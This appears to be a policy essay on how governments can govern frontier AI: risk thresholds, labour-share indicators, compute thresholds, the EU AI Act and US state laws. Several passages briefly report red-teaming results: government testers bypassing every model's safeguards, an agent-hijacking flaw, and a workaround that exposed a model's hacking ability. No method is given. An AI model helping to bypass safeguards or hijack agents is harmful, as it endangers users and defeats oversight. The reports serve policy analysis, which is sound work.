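Opinion polls show that Americans want more caution. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites unnamed polls in a November 2026 episode. They found that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These answers give a government good reason to act, but a government cannot work out from them whether to accept a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million.

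Regulators have sometimes used the risks people already take, such as driving, to infer how much risk they would accept from other useful things. But in 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Most people have no say in whether a developer releases a dangerous model, so a limit based on driving would probably be too loose.

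People may also put up with risks they consider too high. In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues questioned a small group in Oregon, who thought most of the activities and technologies on a list should be safer. The experts in the 2024 survey were neutral on using everyday behaviour to set limits for AI, with an average rating of −0.02.

A citizens' assembly can go further than a poll because its members hear evidence and discuss it before they answer. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI in 2024, and they produced general recommendations. An assembly helping to set a risk threshold would need a narrower question. It might ask members to choose between accepting a model that could speed up cancer research but adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a deadly pandemic, and delaying it by two years, which would halve that chance. Members would take the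 estimates as given and say which option they preferred.

### A slow fall in labour's share of income

Risk thresholds are much harder to apply to the slow effects of AI. Suppose labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 40% over 20 years, as in the earlier tax example. This would be among the largest economic changes in modern history, but there is no event whose probability a regulator could limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might be a convenient period for AI risk thresholds, but in that time the share would fall by an average of one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

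No single model would be to blame either. If 200 model releases contributed equally, each would account for a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for official statistics to detect, so every developer could truthfully say its model had made no measurable difference.

People would also disagree about how bad the change was. Workers' total income would still rise by about 20% over the two decades if the economy grew by 3% a year, but it would fall by about 19% if the economy grew by 1% a year. Someone who mainly cares about living standards might accept the first outcome, while someone who worries about the political power of wealthy owners might reject both.

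Even the size of the fall could be in dispute. A self-employed plumber's income is partly a wage and partly a return on his van and tools, and statisticians have to guess the proportions. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, attributed about a third of the fall in official US figures to how statisticians made this guess.

A threshold could still take the usual form, such as "no more than a 10% chance that labour's share falls below 50% within ten years". Forecasters could estimate that chance, though not very reliably. The difficulty is deciding what to do when the estimate exceeds the limit. A regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market, but blocking the next model would not reverse a decline that older models and thousands of employers had already started.

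Koessler and colleagues recognise that a risk threshold has to leave some effects out. They give the example of a rule that covers harm to users and harm by malicious actors, but not harm to workers whom AI displaces. They also say that regulators should not neglect societal disruption merely because it is hard to measure.

Raman and colleagues include "socioeconomic disruption" among their eight categories of intolerable risk. A system crosses their threshold if it can displace "a substantial number of jobs" without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live on. But a developer cannot test a model for this, because the result depends on a country's welfare system. The same model might be tolerable in Norway and intolerable in a country without unemployment benefits. The threshold would also be reached very late, since labour's share of income could fall to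 40% without crossing it, as long as everyone still had enough to live on.

### Indicators with agreed responses

For slow effects, a government could instead publish a few indicators and decide in advance what it will do if one of them passes a set level. Monetary policy already works somewhat like this in the United Kingdom. The government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England tries to meet it. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do, even if nobody has proved who caused the gap.

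Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest something similar for AI systems that do AI research. The government would specify in advance the point at which automating this research is likely to create severe risks. If automation passed that point, companies would get incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Anthropic's economic policy plan applies the same idea to jobs, using three tiers of unemployment, but it does not bind any government.

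The levels in the following table are invented, but they show how a government could cover the main slow effects:

| Effect | Indicator | Level | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, relative to their peers | 15% below | Subsidies for employers that hire and train beginners |
| Wealth | Labour's share of national income, averaged over five years | 3 points below its starting level | A vote in parliament on shifting taxes from wages to capital |
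| Political power | Share of government AI contracts that go to one developer | Above 50% | A competition inquiry and a search for other suppliers |
| Human control | Share of planted errors in AI-made decisions that officials catch | Below 80% | No further automation in that ministry until officials do better |

The United States would already have passed the first level, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 19%. The subsidies could start while economists still disagreed about whether AI had caused the gap. That is the main advantage over a risk threshold, but the government might pay for a problem that AI did not create. Such a mistake matters little if the response helps young workers anyway, but it would matter a great deal if the response were to restrict AI. Restrictions should therefore require better evidence of the cause than subsidies do.

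An average over several years prevents false alarms but delays the response. If labour's share fell by one point a year from 60%, the yearly figure would reach 57% after three years. The five-year average would reach 57% only after five years, when the yearly figure was 55%.

People also adapt to whatever the government measures. If a ministry had to show that its officials reviewed 90% of AI-made decisions, the officials might click to approve each one without checking it. This is why the table relies on planted errors, where an auditor would slip some wrong decisions into the caseload and count how many the officials noticed.

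The greatest danger is that nothing happens when an indicator passes its threshold. Since 2011 the EU has monitored its members' economies with indicators such as house prices and debt. When a country exceeds the thresholds for some of them, the European Commission may investigate, and a further procedure can end in fines for countries that use the euro. The Commission never opened that procedure in the system's first decade, although it repeatedly found excessive imbalances. The subsidies in the table would avoid this problem if they started automatically.

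### Who could choose the indicators

The choice of indicators is political. A government that tracks only average income, for example, will miss a growing gap between workers and owners. A legislature has the best claim to make this choice, because it can raise the money for the responses and voters can replace its members.

A government that has promised to spend money when an indicator falls should not also produce the figures, because it has a reason to overstate them. An independent statistical office could produce them instead, using tax records and the data on AI use that developers would have to supply. Developers could comment on the levels that trigger spending, like anyone else, but should have no vote on them.

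A citizens' assembly could advise on the risk levels that depend most on values. Ireland used one to prepare for a decision on abortion, a subject its politicians had avoided for decades. In 2017, most of the assembly's 99 members recommended changing the constitution, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI might consider how much of the country's income should go to people who work, or which public decisions a human must always make.

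Each country could choose its own levels, whereas a limit on the risk of a pandemic would have to be the same for all of them. The Philippines could set a level for call-centre employment, and France could set one for the automation of its civil service, without asking each other or the developers for permission.

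## Whether control of computing power lets states govern

Once a government has decided how much risk to accept, it still has to identify the relevant companies and have some leverage over them. Many people who work on AI policy think computing power, or "compute", gives governments a way to do both. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls it the "most promising lever" for democratic control of frontier AI.

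### Why compute attracts regulators

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument its best-known form. A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it. The US government tried to restrict a new encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people have civil liberties, and their skill is hard to measure. Chips are easier to govern for four reasons:

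- Large clusters are hard to hide, since they use so much electricity. One estimate found only about 140 data centres of the largest class in the world in 2023.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one person's work cannot do another's.
- Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Few companies make them. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

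A government that controls compute could therefore see who is training large models, influence who can train them, and cut off those who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these powers governments should use. They also warn that controls could expose private data and commercial secrets, and concentrate power in whoever runs the controls, so they would exempt small-scale computing.

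All this applies mainly to training. Once a developer has trained a model, a single copy can run on relatively few chips, and regulators have little hope of finding every copy.

### How to estimate training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute used to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

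An outsider who doesn't know these figures can estimate the total from the hardware. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each doing a useful 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach the same total in about 65 days. If a developer claimed to have used a tenth of that, its cloud provider would know that something was wrong.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

The example model is above the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP, and below the one in California's SB 53, 10²⁶. Several laws and bills add a test of the company's size or of what the training cost:

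| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the European Commission | None |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | A revenue test, for the heavier duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill in Congress) | Compute worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year |

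The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate other models, according to the Commission's guidelines (copy published by PPC Land, 2025). A much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps identify which models are general-purpose, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly escape the duties the EU places on developers. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, such a company normally takes them on only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the example model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original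 compute.

New York first adopted a broader test, then dropped it. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required compute costs above $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations. It also covered models made by "distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended version adopts California's definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's definition doesn't mention distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue.

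A threshold set in dollars corresponds to more computation as computing gets cheaper. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million. At that price, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold equals about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The paper also cites a finding that the compute one dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. If that continues, the Act's threshold will rise to about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in two years without an amendment, while California's FLOP threshold will cover cheaper and cheaper models.

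Revenue tests exempt small companies, but they can also miss a well-funded company that sells nothing. A start-up with $2 billion from investors might train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and use it only for its own research. In California it would count as a frontier developer but not a large one. The Kill Switch Act would not cover it, because the bill applies to companies that offer their technology to others. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days before Lieu introduced the bill, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

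These laws also differ in who can change their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a state department to recommend changes every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the homeland security secretary would update the definitions by rule every year. That is faster, but it lets one official decide which companies the law covers.

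### A filter for finding models

Compute, measured in FLOP, is only a rough proxy for a model's risk. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means greater abilities, and greater abilities usually mean greater risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and the four quantities were related only through these steps, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8³, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

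Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can calculate its compute before training begins, a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model, and a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold normally gets a weaker model. Tests of ability predict risk better, but nobody can run them until the model exists. So they would have a compute threshold trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, and let the test results determine which safeguards the model needs. They also argue that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. A law against discrimination in hiring, for instance, should apply however small the model is.

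A speed limit works in a similar way. The Institute for Law & AI, using an example from the philosopher Frederick Schauer, notes that police can enforce "Speed Limit 55" much more easily than "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The measure a rule uses in place of its real purpose can also go out of date, as the institute shows with a 1992 law on home copying of music. Congress assumed that families would buy digital tape recorders. Because the law's definitions left out computer hard drives, a court later held that it did not apply to MP3 players.

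In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker expects compute thresholds to fail in much the same way. She objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that loosely defined ways of counting FLOP invite manipulation. She also complained that hardly any model in use in 2024 exceeded the thresholds, although smaller ones were already doing harm. Several newer models have probably passed even 10²⁶, so this last complaint is now somewhat weaker.

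Her most striking evidence is that small models beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. But compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, and it was also newer. The comparison therefore shows that developers learn to use compute better, but it is weaker evidence of whether compute predicts which of this year's models will be the most capable.

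Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, regulators can still use a compute threshold to identify frontier models, even though they learn little about an individual model from it.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that moves with each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A rule covering the top 5%, for example, would apply to ten of 200 new models. This would keep the threshold up to date, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its rivals did. The rule would also cover ten models even if none of the 200 was dangerous.

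### How fast a threshold loses its meaning

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). An ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, would then take less than 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the tenfold fall takes about 1.3 years.

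For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each token, and only those count in the formula. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model competed with some that were well above it.

Whether a regulator should lower the threshold in response depends on what the threshold is for. To keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, the regulator would have to divide it by three every year. To keep covering only the frontier, the regulator would have to raise it as developers use more compute, and Heim and Koessler estimate that this use grows about fourfold a year. Starting from 10²⁶, the two thresholds would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years, a 144-fold difference. The lower threshold would cover a growing number of small companies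 and eventually universities, while the higher one would exempt models as capable as those that first worried the legislature.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The example model, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, might then perform like one trained with at least 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP while remaining below California's threshold. They nonetheless recommend counting only the main run, because fine-tuning used little compute and many companies repeat it. This was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. California and the EU count later training as well, which now looks like the better choice.

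Neither counts the compute used when people run a model. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the example model. A user may get a much better answer by having it write 100 solutions of 10,000 tokens each and keeping the best one. This takes 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one part in 45 million of the training compute.

Distillation is the hardest problem for a threshold. A developer could train a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, many of them written by a larger model, using 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model might be nearly as good as the larger one on many tasks. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* argues that this is unlikely to defeat the EU's law, because the Commission can also classify models by benchmarks and other indicators. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, and the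 threshold was meant to bring models to its attention.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of this criticism but explains that legislators use compute because it gives them an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to provide for replacing the metric as well as changing the number.

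### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than deciding which models to regulate. The law could cover, for instance, developers that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. American regulators already treat banks and insurers this way, because those firms' products change too quickly for rules about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

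A developer could train ten models a year with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each without any of them crossing California's threshold. Together, the models would use 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $630 million at Heim and Koessler's price. A spending test would cover this developer, as well as the start-up with no revenue, which SB 53 regulates more lightly.

A rule for companies can also cover dangers that aren't specific to one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the theft of secret algorithms and sabotage by employees. Such a rule could also help states govern long-term societal effects, because a regulator could ask a company for records of how customers use all its models, including those too small to cross a threshold.

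Spending tests have loopholes too. A company could divide its work among subsidiaries, so the law would have to add up their spending, as SB 53 does for revenue. Accountants would also have to decide what counts as AI research at a company that makes phones or sells advertising. And a small company that finds a much cheaper method stays below the spending threshold, just as its model would stay below a computing threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which a yearly spending test would count.

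### Using compute to trigger duties

Governments can use these tests in very different ways, each based on a different view of what states should do. The mildest is to require developers above a threshold to notify a regulator, test their models or report incidents. Any state with a large market can do this, as the EU does for American companies. A state that hosts developers or data centres can do it even if it has few customers.

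The state also needs a way to check whether developers are reporting their large training runs. To that end, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier proposal to the US government by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, called for cloud companies to verify who their largest customers are, much as banks do.

This use of compute requires little agreement. People who trust private auditors more than officials can accept it because the law might only require the developer to hire an auditor, and those who favour strong state control can accept it as a first step.

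### Capping or slowing development

A government could go further and license training runs above a threshold, as the Just Security essay suggests. Sastry and colleagues discuss technical ways to enforce such limits, such as restricting how many chips can communicate at high speed, or requiring several parties to unlock a large training run. The second method would protect against abuse by a single government as well as by a company, provided the parties are independent.

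The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement in November 2025. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless development stops. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²² FLOP. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 16 such chips would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴.

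These limits are strict enough to forbid developers from repeating the training of many models in use today. The example model would take 36 times the computation at which the ban starts. But the cap would lose its effect if research continued. If training efficiency tripled every year, then in a little over four years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes 10²⁶. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI more efficient or more capable. This research would be much harder to police than chips, since some of it requires only a small computer and a whiteboard, and many countries protect scientific publication.

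Only the United States and China together, with the countries that make chips, could enforce such a cap worldwide. The United States could cap its own developers alone, but would then face the rivalry described earlier. Supporters of a cap must also accept that governments are entitled to forbid a technology many people want, and that they can trust each other's inspections. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will find this easy to accept, but those mainly worried about junior jobs or labour's share of income will not. They also have less reason to accept it, because a cap on training would leave existing models in use and protect the companies that own the best ones from new competitors.

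### Denying chips to rivals

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions work because chipmakers everywhere depend on American designs, software or equipment, and because the Netherlands and Japan have limited exports of the machines that make chips. Hardly any other country could do the same. The Philippines, for example, doesn't make advanced AI chips, so it can't withhold them from other countries.

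It is hard to say how well the controls have worked. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first American rules. Washington banned that version too in 2023. So the controls did not keep a Chinese company from building a strong model, but they may have limited how many it could build and how many customers it could serve. The Just Security essay cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that such controls buy time but are no long-term solution. Sastry and colleagues add that the controls encourage smuggling and give the excluded country a reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually deprive the United States of its leverage.

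Export controls are based on the assumption that it matters which state leads in AI. They do not address how a leading state should treat its own workers or restrain its own developers, and a government can enforce them strictly while requiring nothing of companies at home. They can affect gradual changes abroad, since a country with few chips can run fewer AI systems. Its offices may automate more slowly, but its hospitals and schools also miss the benefits of AI, and its citizens have not chosen either result.

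### Slow effects depend on use

A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and used by 50,000 scientists would cross the American and European thresholds. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and used by 300 million office workers would cross neither, but it would be much more likely to affect how many juniors law firms hire. Bommasani and colleagues expressly left labour out of their advice to California, so it would be unfair to criticise SB 53's threshold for missing effects on employment, which it was never meant to capture.

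The capacity of data centres is more closely tied to use. If customers had the example model generate a trillion tokens a day, running it would take 45 days to use as much compute as training it did. Governments already know how to define large data centres. One bill in the U.S. Congress covered those able to do 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed could reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

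Computing capacity has serious faults as a measure of social change, though. A data centre in Iowa may serve call centres in Manila, so neither country's capacity shows how much AI its own employers use. If models became three times as efficient to run each year, the same data centre would do nine times as much work after two years. The operator's electricity bill also doesn't show whether the chips are drafting contracts or searching for new medicines. A limit on new data centres would slow all these uses equally.

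A tax on compute might raise revenue, but it would do little to change employers' decisions about replacing workers with AI. If an AI system did a translator's yearly work by processing a billion tokens with the example model, it would use 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $560 at Heim and Koessler's price. A 50% tax would add $280, while the translator earns $50,000 a year. Even if running the model cost ten times as much, the tax would be unlikely to change the employer's decision. It would matter more for uses that are barely worth their cost, such as research by a university with little money.

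Public compute would address a different problem by spreading some of the power that comes with owning chips. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud for California. Such a service could let university researchers study models without a developer's permission, and let a ministry run its own system instead of depending on one supplier. A public cloud needs money more than legal authority, so many states could build a small one, although most would have to buy their chips from the few countries that control the supply. It would not slow the loss of junior jobs, and might speed it up if small firms used it to automate.

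The number of users is a better guide to the slow effects than computing power is. The EU already applies special duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there, about a tenth of its population. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to identify the most widely used models. But a company that replaces 5,000 clerks with AI agents might still appear as a single customer, so a regulator would also need to know how much work the agents do and in which occupations.

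Developers and cloud companies hold part of that information, and employers hold the rest. States can regulate employers more easily than chip factories. The Philippine government, for example, licenses many of the country's call centres for tax purposes, and it could require them to report their use of AI as a condition of the tax break.

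## How states have governed frontier AI so far

Since 2023 a few governments have tested frontier models, passed laws about them and, in one case, forced a developer to withdraw two. Three years is short, but long enough to see how much these governments know about AI, how quickly and consistently they act, and whether their measures cover slow effects as well as sudden ones.

### What the AI security institutes know

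In November 2023 the United Kingdom created the first AI security institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with far less. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

Both have found problems that developers missed. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could use them to take control of that computer, and CAISI's own attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

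The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute's staff had also found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, although this was getting harder. They needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

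So governments can hire people who understand frontier models, but neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. Both depend on voluntary agreements. CAISI could examine the Chinese company DeepSeek's models without the company's permission only because anyone can download them. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that lawmakers had no "meaningful insight" into what AI models can do. That claim is exaggerated for the models the institutes have tested, but fair for models that companies use only internally.

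A right of access would help only if the government had enough testers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November that would require developers to submit new models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, which the agency could extend by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

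If the NSA had enough staff for four reviews at a time, it could complete about 48 a year at 30 days each. If developers submitted 60 new or substantially modified models in a year, 12 would reach the public without a complete review. At 60 days per review, the agency would complete only 24, and 36 models would be released without a complete review.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about a proposed testing requirement that relies on CAISI. It adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, testing by the government might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. A draft bill from June would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That would be a large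 increase on CAISI's early funding, but Congress often authorises more than it later provides.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk, agencies were to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days, and the order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licences. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on a single company.

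Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model that it had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, recount press reports that another US company then warned senior officials about a workaround that exposed the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off that night for everyone, including Americans.

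Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, including their foreign staff, and to let its own foreign employees use it. The first customers were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. His letter did not mention Fable 5. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the remaining restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations.

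Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The Mayer Brown lawyers explain why both were legally doubtful. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions, between 2009 and 2014, that using software over the internet without receiving its code is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked this power. Rules about Chinese and Russian intelligence also do not obviously justify excluding a Canadian lawyer. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department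 and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Two days later, a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in handling the weakness and said this had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate, arguing that a narrow way around one safeguard did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer.

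The British institute's testers had defeated the safeguards of every model they examined, which supports Anthropic's last point. But the danger of a weak safeguard also depends on what the model could do without it. In April, Anthropic itself had considered Mythos too good at hacking for general release. A government could reasonably demand stronger safeguards for Mythos than for other models, if it explained what would be strong enough.

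### Regulation by the president

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of action "presidential regulation". According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Meyer and Sitaraman criticise it as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules.

Other developers could not tell from the June order what they had to do, because it contained no test that a model could pass. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike it down, but an order that lasts only a few weeks can end before a court rules. The order also came while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, and a published standard would have made it easier to rule out that officials were punishing the company again.

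Informal pressure leaves even less of a record. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Because this was a request, the company had no order to challenge in court. It called the limited release a temporary step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

The Commerce Department was also inconsistent about China. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The department was therefore willing in spring to let Chinese companies buy chips for training powerful models, but in June it barred Anthropic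 from letting a Canadian use a finished model. Chips and hacking tools pose different risks, but without published criteria it is hard to tell how officials weighed them.

Presidential regulation has the advantage of speed. If Fable 5 had been helping criminals break into hospitals, a government that had to pass a law first would have been too slow to stop it. A legislature can keep this advantage by defining an emergency power in advance, with a time limit, written reasons and quick review by a judge. The alternative is to stretch laws written for other purposes instead of passing suitable ones, which Ramzanali and Lenhart describe as taking on "regulatory debt". Each stretched law makes later rules harder to fit together.

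### The EU's slower method

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots based on large models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU then had to scramble to add rules for generative AI. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

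Developers of all general-purpose models must document how they built them, publish a summary of their training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for and reduce dangers, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand information, examine a model, and order its developer to restrict or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, after giving the company a chance to respond.

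A developer therefore knows its duties in advance and can contest a decision, two protections that Anthropic lacked in June 2026. These procedures take time, however, and four months is too short to tell whether the EU will use its powers against large American companies. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal investigation, into X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later, by which time a frontier model may be obsolete.

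The EU has also postponed part of its AI Act. The Act's stricter duties on "high-risk" uses, such as systems that select job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. Statutes are more stable than letters from a minister, but a legislature can still delay them if it becomes reluctant to proceed or if nobody has written the technical standards on which they depend.

### Laws in the US states

Some US states passed laws on frontier AI while Congress was still debating. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.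 Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

These laws came faster than the EU's, but their penalties are weaker. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in in under half an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. Publicity may deter a large developer more than California's fine does. The state is also willing to use other laws, as its separate lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

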